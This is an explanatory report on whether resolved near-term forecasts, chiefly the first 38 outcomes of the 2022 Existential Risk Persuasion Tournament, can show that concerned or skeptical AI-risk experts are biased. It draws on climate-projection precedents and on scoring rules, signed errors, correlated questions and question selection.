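# Can resolved near-term forecasts show whether concerned or skeptical AI experts are biased?

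## What would it mean for a camp of AI experts to be biased?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization does not recover. People who have thought hard about this risk disagree widely about how likely it is. The concerned camp consists of those who put the probability of such a catastrophe this century at roughly 10% or more, and the skeptical camp of those who put it near or below 1%. Anyone in between belongs to neither camp. Membership depends only on this probability, so a skeptic may still expect AI to become powerful.

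In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides for a joint project. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. All the concerned participants were specialists in relevant fields, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments whose questions resolve within a year or two. Comparing the camps therefore often also means comparing specialists with generalist forecasters.

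Waiting will not settle who is right. If AI does cause human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that outcome will be consistent with both forecasts, because someone who said 20% gave it a probability of 80% and someone who said 0.12% gave it 99.88%. Survival would favor the skeptical figure by a factor of only about 1.25. Researchers normally check small probabilities across many forecasts, by seeing whether about one in a thousand of a forecaster's one-in-a-thousand events happens. They can't do that here because there is only one human civilization. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the resulting trade-off in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, while questions about early indicators resolve quickly but have a debatable bearing on the catastrophe.

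Many of those near-term questions have now resolved. Whether the results can show that either camp is biased depends on what "biased" means.

### Disagreement, error, bias and motive

Disagreement alone is weak evidence that anyone has made a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. An observer knows that one face bears a star and that four faces in all could bear one. The observer could reasonably answer one sixth when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, since only one star is certain, and four sixths when asked whether a star could come up. These answers differ by a factor of four but rest on the same knowledge. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly this kind of ignorance, with little of the randomness of an ordinary die.

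The wording of a question can distort estimates even more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the results of a 2022 tournament, focused on an accompanying survey of the public. Asking for odds instead of percentages had lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but a reader replied that an effect this large could be much smaller for them and still be substantial.

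Forecasts are inaccurate when they are far from the outcomes, and directionally biased when they are too high or too low on average. Suppose one group forecasts ten benchmark scores and misses each by ten points, five times too high and five times too low. A rival group misses each by four points, always too low. The rival group is more accurate, but only its forecasts are biased. Detecting this bias requires keeping the sign of each error (outcome minus forecast), not just its size. Karger and colleagues similarly distinguish bias, which is systematic variation in estimates, from noise, which is random variation.

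A bias is also specific to a kind of question. A group could underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate accidents without contradiction.

Most of the public quarrel is about motive, which does the least to settle whether a camp is biased. If a person would gain from a high estimate, that is a reason to check the estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is too high. People with something to gain are sometimes right, and some take great care to avoid appearing self-interested. Bias also does not require a motive. *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, a commentary by Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has long studied climate assessments, gives an example from baseball. A 2011 study of 3.5 million pitches found that umpires slightly favored pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. When the league installed a camera system that graded the umpires' calls, the bias vanished.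 Such a bias could arise without any umpire intending it. To find it, the researchers needed a large number of calls and an independent record of where the ball went, but no confession from an umpire.

### Two rival suspicions

One possible bias is that experts understate the danger. In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger (2023) complained that many researchers today play down a possibility that Alan Turing took seriously, and asked why more of them were not speaking up. The essay begins with a White House press secretary who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. Fear of being laughed at might keep a researcher quiet. Professional caution also discourages warnings, since a scientist who warns of something unprecedented has little data to cite. And a company that sells AI has an obvious reason not to dwell on how its product might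 end the world.

The opposite suspicion is that the danger is oversold. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a related charge, that technology leaders who talk about catastrophe have a conflict of interest because they work in the industry. Researchers who work on AI risk also have a stake, because their work matters more and gets more attention if the danger is larger.

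Commercial interest could bias experts in either camp. The same firm could profit from looking harmless or from looking all-powerful, so we can't predict the direction of the error just from knowing that the firm has money at stake.

Selection is a more serious worry, because it can bias a camp even if its members are honest. People who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying that risk. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage that one reader quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on short-range questions, where predicting no change is often right. That habit may make them less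 accurate when something new is coming. One commenter in the same discussion suspected that experts tend to overrate the risks and superforecasters tend to underrate them.

Some evidence bears directly on the charge of overstatement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. We would expect this pattern if people look for confirming evidence when a bad score is less likely to embarrass them, but also if the danger really is decades away. Forecasters who give a very low probability for 2100 also face as little risk of embarrassment as those who give a very high one.

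Finally, neither suspicion is an argument about AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about the long-term evolution of life, intelligence, technology and society. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on anyone's incentives.

### The precedent in climate science

Climate scientists faced a similar dispute, but some of their forecasts could already be checked. Critics had accused them for decades of exaggerating, often alleging that they wanted media attention and research money. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues tested the accusation without having to judge the scientists' motives. They collected studies that compared past projections with later measurements, and checked whether the errors tended to overstate or understate climate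 change. Most of the projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

Their clearest case was sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 millimeters a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. More than half of that period had passed before the report came out, so this was only partly a forecast. Temperature had stayed within the projected range, toward the top. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost releases, which makes estimates too low.

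Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists err "on the side of least drama" by demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists do this because they fear raising a false alarm; a general fear of being wrong should make them equally wary of both kinds of error. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman then promised that the agency would not issue another press release until there was "a complete story to tell."

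They thought outside pressure explained less than the ordinary values of science, such as restraint and dispassion, which make a dramatic result feel slightly improper. Their best evidence comes from a debate that involved no industry, in which many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

The evidence for the least-drama hypothesis is thin. Pielke (2013), in a blog post titled *Science is the Shortcut*, counted eleven comparisons in Brysse and colleagues' paper, of which five were accurate, five were underestimates and one was an overestimate. If each of the six misses had been equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would have been underestimates about 11% of the time by luck alone, and two of the five underestimates concern the same quantity, sea level, in successive reports. The selection of cases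 is also a problem. The IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and Pielke named others, including one on the melting of Himalayan glaciers, that would have supported a different conclusion. Brysse and colleagues had conceded that their cases were a small part of all climate projections. The hypothesis therefore remains a plausible conjecture with modest support. The charge that scientists exaggerate for money has less support, since even on Pielke's count only one comparison in eleven was too high.

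The sea-level result is weaker after a longer wait, but it still holds. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over thirty years, and the sea rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so its other components must together have been about 1 centimeter too high. Forecasters can therefore score well overall and still misjudge tail risk, since this projection was nearly right in total but well short on ice sheets, whose collapse could cause a catastrophe.

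Whether a statement looks biased also depends on what it is compared with. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. They found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean toward the severe end of its own technical summaries, though they stay within the accepted ranges. The least-drama hypothesis concerns the gap between projections and what the climate then did, so this comparison between texts does not refute it, contrary to Pielke's reading. Even a summary that picks the top of a range can understate what happens if the range itself is too low.

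### What changes when the subject is AI

Repeating the exercise for AI requires resolved forecasts, which are predictions whose outcomes anyone can now check against criteria that the question's author fixed beforehand. "An AI system will score at least 80% on this test by the end of 2025" can be checked this way, but "AI will soon transform science" is too vague. With enough resolved forecasts, one can also examine calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

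Bias is harder to judge in AI forecasts than in climate projections. Scientists can check sea-level projections against tide gauges and satellite measurements, but no instrument measures how close the world is to an AI catastrophe. The IPCC publishes a collective judgment in successive reports, while a camp of AI experts is a loose group of individuals, so its apparent record depends on whose forecasts are counted. A warning may also prompt people to prevent the disaster it predicts, which worsens the forecaster's score.

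The largest difference is that in climate science, more warming than forecast is also, more or less, worse than forecast, whereas "AI moves faster than forecast" and "AI is more dangerous than forecast" are different claims. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, and a harm forecast is about damage, incidents or dangerous use in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for both in its repeated surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers capability questions, such as how long a task AI systems will be able to complete on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers harm questions, from financial losses and cybercrime to a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than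 10% of the world's population.

A skeptic who underestimated AI progress could correct that error and still give a far lower probability of catastrophe than a concerned expert. That probability is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it does so if it can. Suppose a skeptic puts the first at 50% and the second at 0.2%, for a total of 0.1%. If AI then advances much faster than the skeptic expected and the first number rises to 100%, the total rises to 0.2%, which is one hundredth of a concerned estimate of 20%. Faster progress could also raise the second number, for instance by leaving less time to build safeguards, but that is a claim about harm, which a benchmark score cannot establish.

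## How can forecasts reveal the direction of an error?

The usual scores for forecasts discard the sign of each error, so detecting a tendency to err in one direction requires other measures. Their results depend on which questions they include and whether the outcomes of those questions had separate causes.

### Scores for accuracy

The most common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

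The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, so someone who gave 30% to an event that happened scores 1.74 bits, and someone who gave 70% scores 0.51. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the events are independent, adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the forecaster thought the whole run of outcomes was. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happened gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

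Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who wanted a score that dishonest forecasters could not game, and credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition. Many reasonable-looking scores fail it. If the penalty were the gap between p and y, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain that it will happen. The score would therefore encourage exaggeration.

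Neither score shows whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the square of the forecaster's error, so it doesn't show the error's sign. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. If events happen half the time, a camp that always says 30% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and so does a camp that always says 70%, although their errors are equal and opposite.

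Their logarithmic scores are also equal, at 1.13 bits, but only because the events happen half the time. Machete (2011) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that when the true probability isn't 50%, the logarithmic score favors whichever of two equally large errors is closer to 50%. If events happen 20% of the time, forecasts of 10% and 30% both have an expected Brier score of 0.17, but the expected logarithmic score is 0.79 bits for the 10% forecast and 0.76 for the 30% forecast. Forecasts of harm mostly concern unlikely events, so a camp that overestimated the risk would get a better logarithmic score than a camp that underestimated it by the same amount, even though neither was closer to the truth.

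Averaging scores is also misleading when a question set mixes common and rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen, but says 50% on the coin flips, gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows only how often the rare events happen, but cuts the average score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. Modest skill on benchmark questions can therefore outweigh skill on rare harms in a pooled score, so the two kinds of question need separate averages.

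### Measures that keep the sign

For yes/no questions, the simplest measure of lean is the mean signed error, which is the share of events that happened minus the average forecast. If half the events happen, a camp that always forecasts 30% has a mean signed error of +20 percentage points, and a camp that always forecasts 70% has a mean signed error of −20 points.

When forecasters give a whole distribution for a numerical question, the useful measure is the percentile at which the outcome falls. If the outcome is at the 90th percentile, the forecaster gave a 90% chance that the result would be no higher than it was. Percentiles put benchmark scores, hours and dollars on one scale. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), outcomes clustered toward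 one end usually indicate bias, while clusters at both ends indicate overconfidence without a lean in either direction.

Forecasters often give only an 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. About 10% of outcomes should then fall above the interval and 10% below. If only 60% of outcomes fall inside, the intervals were too narrow, but the other 40% could all lie on one side or split evenly, so researchers need to count the misses above and below separately.

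The table below applies all three measures to two camps, using invented data. A "yes" or a higher number always means faster progress. For the numerical questions, each cell shows the camp's 80% interval, with the percentile of the outcome in brackets.

| Question | Outcome | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a programming contest | Yes | 40% | 80% |
| AI proves a listed theorem | Yes | 30% | 70% |
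| Robot assembles a listed kit | No | 20% | 60% |
| AI runs a lab experiment unaided | No | 30% | 70% |
| Coding benchmark | 72% | 40–70% (93rd) | 65–90% (29th) |
| Computer-use benchmark | 55% | 35–60% (78th) | 58–85% (6th) |
| Longest task completed | 6 hours | 1–5 hours (94th) | 4–20 hours (26th) |
| AI firms' revenue | $30 billion | $12–28 billion (93rd) | $20–60 billion (37th) |

On the four yes/no questions, both camps have a Brier score of 0.245. But half the events happened, while Camp A's average forecast was 30% and Camp B's was 70%. Camp A's forecasts were therefore too low on average, with a mean signed error of +20 points, and Camp B's were too high, with a mean signed error of −20 points. The percentiles show errors in the same directions. On average, the outcomes fall near the 90th percentile of Camp A's distributions and near the 25th percentile of Camp B's. Three of the four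 outcomes lie above Camp A's intervals and none lie below, while one lies below Camp B's intervals and none lie above.

Camp A looks too slow and Camp B too fast, but the evidence is stronger against Camp A. If the questions were independent and Camp A's intervals were well calibrated, three or more of the four outcomes would land above them only about 0.4% of the time. Camp B's single miss is unremarkable, because at least one of four outcomes would fall below well-calibrated intervals about 34% of the time. All four outcomes fell below Camp B's medians, but four outcomes would land on the same side of the median by chance one time in eight.

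A combined score can also hide the direction of an error. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) recommend the interval score, which for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it. Lower scores are better. On the revenue question, Camp A scores 16 + 10 × 2 = 36 and Camp B scores 40, so Camp A does better even though only Camp B's interval contained the outcome. Bracher and colleagues suggest showing the penalties for outcomes above and below the interval separately. Bosse and colleagues warn that these two totals can be unequal even for a well-calibrated forecast. Revenue can triple but cannot fall below zero, so a few large misses above the interval may outweigh many small ones below it.

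The sign of a published error depends on the order of subtraction, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same order. Medical researchers call the signed error calibration-in-the-large. In *Perioperative risk scores*, as in this report, a positive value means that events were more common than predicted. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as predictions minus outcomes, so a positive value there means that events were less common than predicted. Bosse and colleagues' bias measure runs from −1 to 1, and −1 means that the whole forecast lay below the outcome.

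A signed error near zero does not show skill. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that a supermarket could shuffle its sales forecasts at random among its products, or overestimate all its best sellers and underestimate everything else, and still be unbiased on average. Tichy therefore recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value and checking the average outcome in each group. For a camp of AI experts, that means looking separately at the events to which it gave probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 90%.

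### Which way does "yes" point?

Signed errors cancel or add up correctly only if "yes" means more AI progress on every question, or less on every question. Suppose a camp gives 30% to "an AI system will win the contest by December" and 30% to "no AI system will score above 50% on the exam by December", and both resolve yes. The camp expected too little progress on the contest and too much on the exam, but both signed errors are +70 points, so their average wrongly suggests a strong lean. Rewording the exam question as "some AI system will score above 50%" changes the forecast to 70% and the outcome to no. The exam error becomes −70 points, and the average is zero. The Brier score is 0.49 under either wording, so it doesn't reveal the inconsistent wording.

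AI questions must be coded separately for which answer means faster progress and which means more danger, and many don't fit either category cleanly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyze a survey of forecasts for 2025 that asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk. A yes could mean that the models had become more capable or more dangerous, or that the company was willing to report the risk. A new safety law is even harder to classify, because it could be a sign of greater danger or of better protection.

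Someone has to assign these directions before the outcomes are known. Suppose ten questions resolve, and six of them clearly show forecasts that were too slow in three cases and too fast in three. An analyst who classifies the other four afterwards can, in good faith, find a reason to put them all on the same side, turning an even record into seven to three. If a question could count in either direction, it is safest to leave it out of the signed average and report it separately.

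### Comparing camps with simple rules

A signed error shows whether a camp's forecasts were too slow or too fast, but not whether anyone could have done better. Judging that requires comparing each camp's forecasts with ones that take no expertise. A no-change baseline predicts that next year's value will equal today's, and a trend-extrapolation baseline assumes that the recent rate of change will continue.

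Suppose that, in the table's revenue question, the firms were earning $10 billion when the camps made their forecasts, after doubling in the previous year. The no-change baseline is then $10 billion and the trend baseline is $20 billion. If Camp A's median was $18 billion, it was $12 billion below the $30 billion outcome, but the trend baseline was already $10 billion too low. Most of Camp A's error therefore came from growth speeding up, which anyone extrapolating the trend would also have missed. If Camp A had instead forecast $12 billion and revenue had come in at $20 billion, the evidence of bias would be much stronger, because the trend would have been exactly right and the whole error would have come from Camp A's decision to discount it.

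The no-change baseline guards against the opposite mistake of crediting a camp with insight when little has happened. In a quiet year, a camp that doubts every claim of progress will score well, but so will a rule that always predicts no progress. The camp has shown some understanding only if it beats that rule, for instance by identifying the few things that did change.

Baselines depend on accurate starting values. The 2025 survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies. That figure included an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If two people both expected revenue to triple, the one who started from the survey's figure would forecast about $14 billion, and the one who started from Epoch AI's would forecast about $19 billion. The first would seem to expect slower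 growth than the second, even though they held the same view of AI.

Saturated benchmarks, on which AI systems score close to the maximum, cause a related problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecast of 95% can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. On a set of such benchmarks, raw signed errors make every forecaster appear to overestimate progress, and a straight trend line soon passes 100%. Using the outcome's percentile in each forecaster's distribution avoids this distortion if the distribution puts no probability above 100%.

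### One surprise can cause nine misses

Suppose a camp misses on ten questions, and progress was faster than it forecast on nine of them. If the questions were independent and each miss were equally likely to be in either direction, the chance of at least nine misses in the same direction would be 22 in 1,024. That is a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, which many researchers would accept as evidence of bias.

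Questions about AI are seldom independent, though. A new training method can raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use within a few months, and a camp that did not foresee the method will predict too little progress in all three. Epoch AI notes that the benchmarks in the 2025 survey were quite correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability. The best known score on one of these benchmarks, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its model o3. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made after it was about 10% above.

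Statisticians can work out how much information such correlations destroy. Let each of n errors have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Medical researchers call this factor the design effect. As *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains, they need it for trials that randomize whole groups of people, such as all the patients of a clinic, who tend to resemble each other. Dividing n by the factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

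n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 38 questions with ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 37 × 0.3 = 12.1, so the 38 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Even weak correlations matter in a large set. With ρ = 0.01, a thousand questions are equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

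Nine misses in ten on the same side are much more likely to arise by luck if one surprise can affect every outcome. If there is a 30% chance that one surprise pushes all ten outcomes to the same side, and a 70% chance that the ten fall independently, the correlation between the sides of any two outcomes is 0.3. The probability that at least nine fall on the same side is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.32, compared with about 0.02 if the outcomes were always independent.

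Recruiting more forecasters does not solve the problem. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the general point that measuring more than one person in a cluster has no advantage if everyone in it is identical. In the 2025 survey, 111 people gave valid 80% intervals for AI revenue, but all the intervals were tested against the same revenue figure. The answers show a lot about how this group saw the question, but very little about whether it would err in the same direction on the next one.

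Comparing the two camps' errors on identical questions does not show which camp is biased, even though the same surprise affects both. Subtracting one camp's signed error from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between their forecasts, which anyone could have calculated before any question resolved. That difference shows which camp expected faster progress, but only the outcomes can show which camp was wrong, and the surprise makes the outcomes of different questions correlated.

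No standard test solves this problem. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are so often correlated. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other across places and times. The effective sample size is only as accurate as the value of ρ used to calculate it, and questions from a single year are a poor basis for estimating ρ because we can't tell from them whether the whole year was unusual.

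Forecasts from several separate periods are more informative than many forecasts from one period. Paleka and colleagues recommend using periods that do not overlap, with new forecasts made at the start of each, so that no single event affects all of them. If a camp's forecasts were too slow in 2022, 2024 and 2026, each time for a different reason, that would be stronger evidence of bias than if they were too slow on 38 questions in the same year.

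Correlation can also make a camp look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who gives each party an even chance of winning the next US presidential election, but answers every question about 2025 as if one of them had already won. Half the time, this forecaster scores very well. A camp that bases all its answers on one scenario for AI, whether a boom or a stall, would also score very well whenever that scenario came true.

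### How the choice of questions creates a bias

Even ideal forecasts can look biased if someone picks the questions after seeing the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. The ideal forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of the ideal forecasts. Across all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was only 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

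This happens because outcomes are partly luck. The highest outcomes are mostly those raised by good luck, so even an ideal forecast will usually have been below them. Tichy gives an example where such an error is unavoidable. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts for that group were all too high. Neither result is evidence of a flaw in the forecaster.

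Outside simulations, people often judge forecasters on a selected set of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues describe how, after the 2008 financial crisis, the press sought out economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight, though someone who predicts a crisis every year will have predicted any crisis that occurs. Similarly, an article that covers only AI advances nobody expected will make every forecaster seem to have underestimated progress, and one that covers only broken promises will have the opposite effect.

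Writing questions from news reports has a similar effect, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that one such set included a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. If questions about AI come from headlines about new abilities and incidents, too many of them resolve yes, and the forecasts appear to underestimate both progress and harm.

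A subtler problem is that scoring questions long before their deadlines can make accurate forecasts look too low. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and 30 of them do happen, 15 by the end of 2026. Someone who scores the resolved questions at the end of 2026 will find 15 that resolved yes and none that resolved no, because no question can resolve no until 2030. The forecasts will appear to be 70 points too low, even though they are exactly right on average. Many questions about AI have this form. Paleka and colleagues' remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date.

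Choosing questions in advance prevents these errors, but the mix of topics still matters. More than half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a benchmark for testing AI forecasters, concerned security and defense, largely because they came from a database of armed conflicts. A set of AI questions can be just as lopsided. If a camp underestimates progress in coding and overestimates it in robotics, the direction of its average error will depend on how many questions of each kind the organizers included. Reporting results by topic at least lets readers see both errors.

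Looking back at surprises also encourages people to treat every unlikely event that happens as a forecasting mistake. If a camp gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the signed error is +90 points. But if nine other events with 10% forecasts do not happen, they contribute −10 points each, and the average over all ten is zero. If a camp correctly gives each of twenty independent events a 10% chance, about two should happen. There is a 12% chance that none will happen and about a 4% chance that five or more will. With fewer or correlated forecasts, only a very lopsided record can show that 10% was too low.

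A single event can still be evidence for one camp over the other. Suppose Camp A gave an event a 10% chance and Camp B gave it 60%. If the event happens, the evidence favors Camp B's forecast by six to one, a difference of 2.6 bits on the logarithmic score. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favors Camp A's forecast by 90 to 40, or a little more than two to one. Neither outcome would prove the losing forecast was an error, since a forecaster who says 10% expects such events to happen about one time in ten.

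## What did the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show once its first questions resolved?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked the same people about near-term events and about human extinction, so researchers can check whether those who forecast near-term events well differ from the others in their views on extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, so participants submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts who typically worked in university departments, research labs or think tanks.

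### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of the main arguments on both sides.

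The organizers paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would move other people's views in the right direction, so the persuasion prizes were meant for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers could not wait for the outcomes of questions about years after 2030, so they instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

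Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Practical problems may have contributed. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, after the details of the question had faded, and that the team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames." Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated topic. The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller, 22-person project on AI.

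A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. This is a guess, because nobody tested the participants' personalities. But the expert forecasts came from people willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and other specialists might have answered differently.

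### What each group thought of the risk from AI

The table gives the median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute published for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" includes any outcome in which AI reduces the population below 5,000.

| AI causes... | Superforecasters | AI experts |
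|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| a catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither of the tournament's definitions exactly matches existential catastrophe. "Extinction" is narrower, because it leaves out a permanent collapse with more than 5,000 survivors, and "catastrophe" includes disasters from which civilization would recover. Still, the median superforecaster seems to have belonged to the skeptical camp, while the median AI expert, who gave extinction a 3% chance, probably belonged to neither.

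Although the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the scores, which the institute released in September 2025.

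Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about language model benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave these outcomes.

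| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the outcomes would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But the same general improvement in language models raised the results on all four. If the four results therefore count as only one piece of evidence, they favor the experts by about three to one, the typical ratio for a single question.

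Other early errors in the AI forecasts came from the same boom. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the superforecasters' forecast of the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong before the deadline. The forecast must have been too low, since the record can only rise. This error adds little independent evidence, because larger training runs were one reason benchmark scores rose.

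By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tons that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times.

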